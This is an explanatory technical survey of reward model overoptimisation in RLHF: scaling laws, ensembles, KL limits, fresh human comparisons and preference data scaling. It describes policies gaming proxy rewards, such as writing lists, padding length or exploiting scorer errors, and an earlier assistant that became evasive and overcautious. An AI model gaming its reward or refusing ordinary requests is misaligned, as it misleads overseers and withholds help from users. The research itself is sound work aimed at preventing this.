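Tracing the rise and fall of quality with human judges would have taken an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. Most later tests of overoptimisation use the same setup.

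They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, this is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, that is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. (Strictly, the formula is an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*) Proxy scores rise roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of this square root, d. The gain in gold reward R over the starting policy was

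best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, and reaches zero at about 24 million. Best-of-n sampling overoptimises slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

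Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. It also needs a much larger KL divergence to reach the same gold reward, so KL divergence is not a comparable measure of optimisation across the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

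The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. A larger reward model therefore barely changed early progress but let the policy go further before quality declined.

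The amount of data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing, and going over the same comparisons repeatedly made little difference. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for guessing. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

The size of the policy made little difference, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. It gained less from training because it started out better. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems able to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They thought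 the models of 2022 were too weak to do that, which is harder to assume about today's models.

One of their examples also shows the limits of the gold model. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 1,000, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model, an ordinary case of overoptimisation. Out of 30,000, it was an answer that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the right answer.

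The gold model stands in for annotators, whose choices are only a proxy for what people intend. Gao and colleagues name this gap between choices and intent as the main thing their experiments leave out. A policy trained on real human choices can overoptimise those choices as well as the reward model that predicts them, so the total loss of quality may be larger than their curves show.

### The same pattern in games and in DPO

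Overoptimisation also occurs outside language tasks. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs on Atari games, froze them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. Starting with a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier, but it did not help significantly in any of the nine games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents did much worse than those trained alongside a changing reward model. These agents had found behaviour that sharply increased the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

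As with Pong, such episodes did not last when annotation continued during training, though the score dropped for a while in some runs, particularly when the labels were noisy. Most of these labels came from a program that had access to the game score, so it could detect a worthless trick more reliably than a person would.

DPO might avoid this problem because it has no separate reward model whose errors a search could find. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which have different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

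Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. When the constraint was loose, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The decline was largest for the smallest model. IPO, whose loss favours a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever wider one, had the smallest decline, with little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

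Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which leaves too much undetermined. The loss depends on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers change relative to each other, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Their probability must then shift to answers outside the pairs, and the data do not determine which ones.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

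### Could a proxy be safe however hard one optimises it?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxy rewards that would never lead to hacking. They call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if changing the policy in a way that raises the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot's policy is just a list of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because switching to a list with a higher proxy total never lowers the true total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. The robot could raise its proxy reward from 0 to 1 by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which would leave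 the owner with one clean room instead of two.

Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten gets a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. When all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is useless because it is the same for every policy. The result also holds when only policies close to the highest proxy reward are considered. A language model samples its words at random, so the rule applies to it. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always a nontrivial unhackable proxy that simplifies or refines the true ranking.

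This proof matters less in practice than it seems to. A single pair of policies ranked the wrong way round makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. The definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find and which would not be a problem. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of an unhackable proxy is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

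*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what developers worry about, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses it. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. By that standard, a decline from the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve counts as hacking only if the true reward falls below its starting level.

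If the reward model cannot be perfect, the practical options are to make its errors harder to exploit through training, limit how far the system is optimised against it, or correct the errors as they appear.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Reward models trained with different random seeds make partly different mistakes, so an answer that one of them badly overrates may get a sensible score from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined five reward models in three ways. They used the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

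score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, but its lowest score is 1, which is below 1.5. With λ = 0.5, its penalised score is also lower, 0 against 1.5, because its variance is 4.

Coste and colleagues tested these scores with a gold model, sampling up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, the improvement was about 75%. The two pessimistic scores showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the plain average did when the labels were flipped. Under PPO, pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

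Results with human preference data are less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five versions of the underlying language model that differed only in their random seed. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two reward models built on different versions gave the highest score to different answers, out of 16, more than half the time.

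Averaging five reward models with different underlying versions was the best defence against reward hacking, though not by a wide margin. In best-of-n sampling on the summary task, the chosen answers beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared a version and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was another large reward model trained on the same preference data. The researchers saw more reward hacking when they used a language model with no exposure to those data as the judge.

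All the reward models in the ensemble shared some faults, so averaging did not correct them. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

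Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind this. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

Averaging five reward models cuts the variance of their error to a fifth if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6 of the original if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, five models reduce the variance about as much as 1.7 independent models would, and adding more models could never reduce it further than two independent models would.

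Afrin and Shihab also show that searching over n answers is expected to inflate the chosen answer's score by at most √(2 log n) times the standard deviation of the reward models' average error. This bound ignores any constant offset for the prompt and assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. If each model's error has standard deviation σ, the bound for 1,000 answers is 3.7σ for one model, 2.9σ for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.7σ for five with independent errors.

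Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal the errors they share. If all of them overrate lists by one point, they produce the same scores that accurate models would produce if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so developers need outside evidence of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained policy's gold reward approaches the best achievable, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the reward models share a bias, they lead the policy towards the biased goal instead.

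Running five reward models is also expensive. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, obtain a pessimistic score from one. In the training algorithm they use, an answer becomes more likely if it scores above the average of its group and less likely if it scores below. What matters most is therefore whether the reward model puts the answer on the correct side of the average. Their method calculates how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to move the answer to the other side. That distance is

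Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the answer's score minus the group average, h is the hidden state from which the reward model computes the score, and h̄ is the group's average hidden state. Training then multiplies the answer's influence by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. An answer whose position depends on small details of the weights has little influence, or even a reversed one if Δ is smaller than ε.

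Ono and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, a penalised ensemble and two other defences, on summaries and general instructions. Their method had the highest win rate in most settings, as measured by a gold model. It should help most with unstable scores, which shift when the reward model's last layer is changed slightly. A reward model that has firmly learned to favour lists will still score them highly after such a change, so the method will treat those scores as reliable.

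### Limiting how far the policy moves

The measured benefit of the KL penalty is modest. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the size of the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, so it helped no more than stopping training early would have. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

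Stopping early can still help if the developer knows when to stop, but developers can't see the gold reward in real training. A penalty strong enough to be safe can also prevent real improvement. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which made the final policy markedly worse. With a pessimistic ensemble, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

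The KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger. It does not distinguish harmless changes in phrasing from harmful changes in content, and a small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal while raising the KL divergence only slightly.

### Fresh comparisons

The remaining defence is to have people judge the trained policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They relied very little on the KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points off the reward.

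They first checked for overoptimisation without a gold model. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. Early in training, both reward models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the reward model not used to train the policy gave lower scores than the other. The gap was smaller for larger reward models. This test takes few resources and any developer can run it, but it misses errors that both halves of the data produce.

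For example, an earlier version of their assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. To collect data on harmful requests, the researchers had asked annotators to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two answers. The data therefore contained examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Evasive answers scored very well, and training pushed the policy's harmlessness scores to the top of the range in the data while its helpfulness could still improve.

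For the helpfulness data, the team gave annotators its newest policies to evaluate about once a week for five weeks. It added the new comparisons to the old ones, then retrained the reward model and the policy. It kept several versions of the policy in use at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, and varied answers make better training data.

Bai and colleagues tested whether newer comparisons are better or just more numerous by training two policies with the same settings and the same amount of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of best-of-n answers and 15,000 involving policies already trained with human feedback. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy.

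Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that, if α and β stay the same throughout, k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k will end with a gold reward βd log k higher than a single round of distance d. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, a third round adds 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd, so the benefit of each extra round should shrink quickly.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the annotator. Each round generally narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained at the end. After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance even when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 prompts, the same number as in the first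 round, so newer data helped independently of quantity. Training on the data from all four rounds worked best.

These gains may be smaller in practice, because the experiment started with a weak reward model, which had 70 million parameters and was trained on 1,000 prompts. The experiment also differs from the situation in the formula, since the most reliable procedure began each round from the original policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had overoptimised badly often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting from the original policy avoids this but discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds.

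A cheaper alternative is to reuse old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann et al., 2025) retrains the reward model with more weight on the comparisons that best match what the current policy writes. However, reweighting cannot help with kinds of answers that are absent from the old comparisons, and those answers most need human judgement.

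As in OpenAI's summary project, new labels become harder to learn from as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of comparisons between the original model's answers, 70% for best-of-n answers and 67% for answers from the latest policies. Even after five weeks of updates, the improvement annotators saw in the policy did not match what the reward model predicted.

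## How much do more comparisons and larger models improve a reward model?

Fresh comparisons help to control overoptimisation, but developers have to keep paying for them. Meta gathered more than a million human comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) and needed new ones before each round of training. The method would scale better if cheaper data or a larger network could replace some of this labour.

### The price of a comparison

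In the 2017 experiments, annotators judged a pair of clips in 3 to 5 seconds. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult request. They probably spent most of that time reading, because annotators who also marked individual passages needed only 9% longer. Each passage they disliked provided another training pair, so one session produced about ten pairs instead of one.

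Lambert estimates that a human comparison in 2026 costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a person and $0.06 for an AI model. The ratio of human to AI prices has therefore grown from about 11 to more than 100.

At $1 and seven minutes each, 15 million human comparisons would cost $15 million and take about 1.7 million hours, or 870 years of full-time work. Researchers who want data on that scale need to either use judgements people have already made or get machines to do most of the labelling.

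### Learning from forum votes

Members of online forums vote on one another's answers for free. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Anthropic used such votes in an extra training stage called preference model pre-training. A language model first learned from millions of pairs built from public data, including answers on Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. It then learned the target task from a much smaller set of comparisons.

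The researchers tested this on seven datasets, including OpenAI's Reddit summaries and several sets of moral judgements. With 500 pairs from the task itself, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, though less. Forum data could therefore replace some task-specific comparisons, especially when those were scarce.

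Askell and colleagues were surprised to find that a cruder training signal transferred better to new tasks than detailed rankings. They made two copies of each answer in a forum pair, one starting with the word "good" and the other with "bad". The model learned to prefer the "good" copy of the better answer and the "bad" copy of the worse one. Compared with learning the original rankings, this raised accuracy after training on a new task by about 5 percentage points with 500 task-specific pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on detailed rankings has to unlearn some of them when a new task ranks answers differently.

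### Fifteen million pairs

In *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University studied how the benefit grows with the amount of forum data, which Askell and colleagues had not done. They first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. StackExchange gave the best results on every benchmark they used, so they collected about 15 million pairs from it. For each question they picked two answers with different vote totals and labelled the one with more votes as preferred. Pairs separated by one or two votes were about as useful as pairs separated by more than ten.

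They then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once, and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test. One kind pairs a good answer with a flawed one that may contain an inserted factual error or miss the point of the question. The objective tests cover mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instructions, where the right answer can be checked. The subjective tests record which answer people, or GPT-4 in one case, picked as better.

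| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers (3 tests) | Improved with more data | Improved | Improved |
| Objective questions (6 tests) | No improvement on any | Slight improvement on two, worse on some harder ones | Improved on all six |
| Subjective preference (3 tests) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The loss on the flawed answers followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by roughly the same percentage. Forum votes therefore seem to provide good evidence about mistakes, provided the model is large enough to detect them. This is encouraging for efforts to prevent reward hacking, since many hacks rely on answers that look good but are wrong.

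### Does style explain the flat results?

Wang and colleagues suspect that scores on the subjective tests depend partly on style. As training went on, their models relied less on length, but the people and AI systems that labelled some of the tests may still have favoured long answers. A reward model could then get better at judging content without scoring higher on these tests.

Their training records support the first half of this explanation. When the longer of two forum answers had won, the model picked it 82% of the time from very early in training. When the shorter one had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly throughout training. The model first learned that longer answers tend to win and only later learned the exceptions, much as the WebGPT reward models did in the 2023 work on length.

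The researchers also used their reward models to choose the best of 256 answers, and AI judges assessed the choices. Whether more forum data helped depended partly on the judge's instructions. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the instructions say nothing about concision, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

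However, style cannot explain all of these results. HelpSteer2, one of the subjective tests, uses trained annotators who follow strict guidelines. Its results were flat, and correcting for length and formatting barely changed them. The correction made a large difference on the other two tests. It also revealed an advantage of the 72-billion-parameter model over the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three tests, but more training data still did not help. Style may therefore have hidden the benefit of a larger model, but it may not be why additional data had no benefit.

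Noisy labels are another possible cause. In *RMB* (2024), the source of one of the subjective tests, human annotators agreed with one another on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. Such noise limits accuracy, and it can also make the loss rise even when a model's rankings stay the same. Suppose a model's rankings match the labels on 70% of pairs. If its two scores for each pair differ by 1, its average loss is 0.61. If further training doubles the difference to 2, the loss rises to 0.73, because the larger difference increases the loss on pairs the model ranks differently from the labels.

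Forum voters and chatbot users seem to want partly different things, which is a more likely explanation for the results than noise, and more votes from the forum cannot correct that. Noise does not explain why the extra data still had no benefit after the style correction, which also rescales the scores to fit the test and so removes the penalty for overconfidence. The models had also not reached the limit of what the labels allow. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs was 62.8% accurate, while a model of the same size trained on a mixture of ordinary preference data reached 65.5%. Wang and colleagues draw a similar practical conclusion, expecting progress on subjective preferences to come from better annotation and modelling rather than from more pre-training data.

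### What carries over from mathematics

Surprisingly, a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics forum correctly predicted 62.9% of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on all of StackExchange. On the four other benchmark averages, the two models were within 2.5 points of each other. Restricting the training data to programming questions made little difference either.

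Wang and colleagues' conclusion that human preferences do not depend on the domain is too strong. The mathematics and programming forums share a website, a voting system and a culture that values complete, correct answers. A model may learn these general qualities from any of the forums without learning what makes a condolence letter tactful. The choice of community mattered more than the choice of topic, since the model trained on Reddit was only 55.1% accurate on the Chatbot Arena votes.

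Forum training was also a useful starting point for fine-tuning on other preference data. The researchers fine-tuned models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the forum stage raised accuracy on a set of coding problems from 70.5% to 78.8% when the later dataset had about 7,000 pairs. With about 800,000 pairs, accuracy was 82.3% without the forum stage and 82.4% with it. On Chatbot Arena votes, the corresponding gains were 1.9 and 0.8 percentage points. As in the 2021 experiments, forum data helped mostly when other comparisons were scarce.

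### Cleaning a pool of 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Skywork AI found that combining existing public preference datasets did not improve a reward model. A model trained on nearly all the popular datasets together averaged 68.9 points over seven benchmarks, slightly less than the 69.4 of a model trained on the best single dataset.

One of the datasets supports the idea that forum voters and chatbot users differ. A model trained on about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes was 69.4% accurate on a separate set of such votes, while the model trained on all the data was 65.5% accurate. Labels from Arena users were the most useful for predicting Arena users' choices, and adding other people's data made the predictions less accurate. However, the Arena-trained model averaged only 61.7 over the seven benchmarks.

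Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public pairs, more than 99% of which contained text written by AI models, and cleaned them in two stages.

In the first stage, AI models described what each request was about, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then verified a sample of the pairs. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. For each pair it judged wrongly or with low confidence, they took up to eight similar pairs from the pool. AI models labelled these new pairs after seeing similar human-verified examples. The researchers repeated the process eight times and collected about a million pairs.

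In the second stage, which involved no people, the researchers trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone and used it to check the rest of the pool. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and also with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs, on which they trained seven reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The best averaged 85.8 points, compared with 73.8 for the leading earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. An eighth, experimental model, also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6.

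Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, or less than 0.5% of the final training data, although the researchers reported only that the number was below 500,000. At the highest price, 120,000 pairs would have cost $84,000, not counting the authors' unpaid time or the AI models' labelling.

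### What the human labels contributed

To find out what made the difference, Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage without human guidance, using only AI labels and the current reward model to select pairs. These are the average benchmark scores, from an earlier version of the data:

| Rounds completed | No cleaning | AI only | Human-guided | Human-guided, rejected labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
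| 0 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Uncleaned data added little, even when the team trained on 12 million more pairs. Over eight rounds, human-guided cleaning gained 8 points and AI-only cleaning gained about 3. The last column also includes pairs that failed the checks, with their labels reversed. Adding these pairs helped at every round, so many of the original public labels must have been wrong. In a separate check on the second stage, people agreed with 92% of the reversals.

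Another experiment suggests that human judgement alone adds little. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, as in most preference labelling, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. With the AI-written notes on what to look for, the gain was 1.1 points. With search engines, AI assistants and the full set of rules, it was 3.2. The three groups of pairs differed from one another by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided annotators may have been zero. Most of the improvement therefore came from careful checking, which people and machines did together.

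The AI-only results also depend on the judges available in 2025. The researchers could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models then available on a large scale. Models have improved a great deal since, so the advantage of human guidance may now be smaller.

The cleaned data cover some kinds of preference better than others. Annotators prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide on. The researchers estimate that about three-quarters of the pairs have an objectively better answer, and more than 95% are in English. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not capture minority preferences. Removing contradictory labels makes a reward model more consistent, but when labels conflict because people want different things, it also removes information about those differences.

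### What a larger model adds

Reward models trained on the same 26 million pairs and built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew. The choice of starting language model could matter more than size, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 85.8, which is 6.5 points above the Qwen3 model of the same size.

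The more accurate reward models also trained better policies. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and averaged its results on four tests of instruction-following. The policy scored 38.2 with their 4-billion-parameter reward model and 40.9 with their 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 34.4 with an earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model, so in this case cleaner data helped more than a network several times larger.

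However, accuracy on a fixed test does not always predict how useful a reward model will be in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose between short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, while others answered immediately. The researchers then used these choices to train policies with a form of DPO that collects new answers as the policy changes. Among judges that answered immediately, larger ones generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Size had a less regular effect among the reasoning judges.

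At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses as in chess. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501.

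These ratings came from another AI model, with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes on stories. Like the judges that came out ahead, it answered without reasoning first and was trained by the same method, so it may share some of their biases. A small follow-up with a different AI evaluator was inconclusive. The results support larger judges more clearly than they support judges that skip the reasoning.

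### Why returns on data diminish

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a theory of how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. Earlier work on overoptimisation measured how gold reward changes with KL divergence, but found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data.

Their model is a selection problem over a large stock of possible answers, whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of answers before seeing the prompt. The policy then picks a relevant answer, and its gain is the expected quality of that answer minus μ.

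One limit comes from the KL budget K, the distance that the policy may move from its starting point. For any positive number t, a standard inequality from information theory gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side has its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. This matches the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw early in optimisation.

The data impose a limit of their own. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nobody has any information about the other answers, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than find the best of the relevant answers that annotators have compared. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Allowing for prompts with no such answers adds 1 to the count. Since both limits apply,

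gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Annotators can completely rank √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, which takes about M comparisons, and the policy can then choose the highest-ranked relevant answer. When the budget and the data are both large, the gain is at least about 71% of the upper limit. Noisy labels slow progress but don't change the form of the law.

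The theory suggests setting the KL budget to about log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy misses some of the possible gain, and with a larger one it risks overoptimisation. More data therefore justify only slightly harder optimisation, since ten times as many comparisons add just 2.3 nats to the budget.

### How well the law fits

To test the law, the researchers replaced the annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which compared 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 real user prompts. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each small model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average quality the chosen answers reached, as judged by the large model.

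For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) law also explained between 94.7% and 99.1% of the variation for larger reward models, for noisy labels and for a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weak evidence for the square root. A curve based on log M itself explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and fit slightly better than the proposed law when that model's labels were noisy. Over the range tested, the two curves never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise if they share the same endpoints. However, the square root fit better in tests of the larger reward models with noise-free labels.

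The main weakness is the simulated annotator. A single reward model has one consistent set of preferences, even when the researchers add random noise to its choices, whereas people differ from one another and can misjudge an answer in the same direction. The experiment therefore cannot show how much data it takes to learn what a varied group of people intends. The researchers also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, without training any policies.

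The theory simplifies a great deal. The large model's scores for the four prompts examined were not normally distributed. More importantly, the theory treats answers as unrelated, so comparing two of them gives no information about a third. Real reward models can judge new answers because those answers resemble old ones, as the transfer from mathematics shows, so the formula is not a strict upper limit for a neural network. The experiment also increased the number of prompts and comparisons together, so it cannot separate the benefit of covering more prompts from that of collecting more comparisons per prompt.

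### What breadth might cost

With those reservations, the formula can illustrate why a general reward model may need far more data than a specialised one. Suppose annotators have made 300,000 comparisons and the KL budget is large enough not to matter. The limit is then σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), and we only need to know how much of the data is relevant to a typical prompt.

| Share of compared answers relevant to a prompt | Relevant answers | Upper limit on gain | Comparisons needed for a limit of 5.2σ |
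|---|---|---|---|
| All (p = 1) | 600,000 | 5.2σ | 300,000 |
| 1 in 30 | 20,000 | 4.5σ | 9 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | 200 | 3.3σ | 900 million |

Because of the logarithm, spreading the same data over many unrelated tasks lowers the limit only moderately. Even when one answer in 3,000 is relevant, the limit is still more than 60% of its highest value. But p and M affect the limit only through their product, so a reward model whose data are 3,000 times less relevant needs 3,000 times as many comparisons to reach the same limit. At $1 per comparison, they would cost $900 million instead of $300,000.

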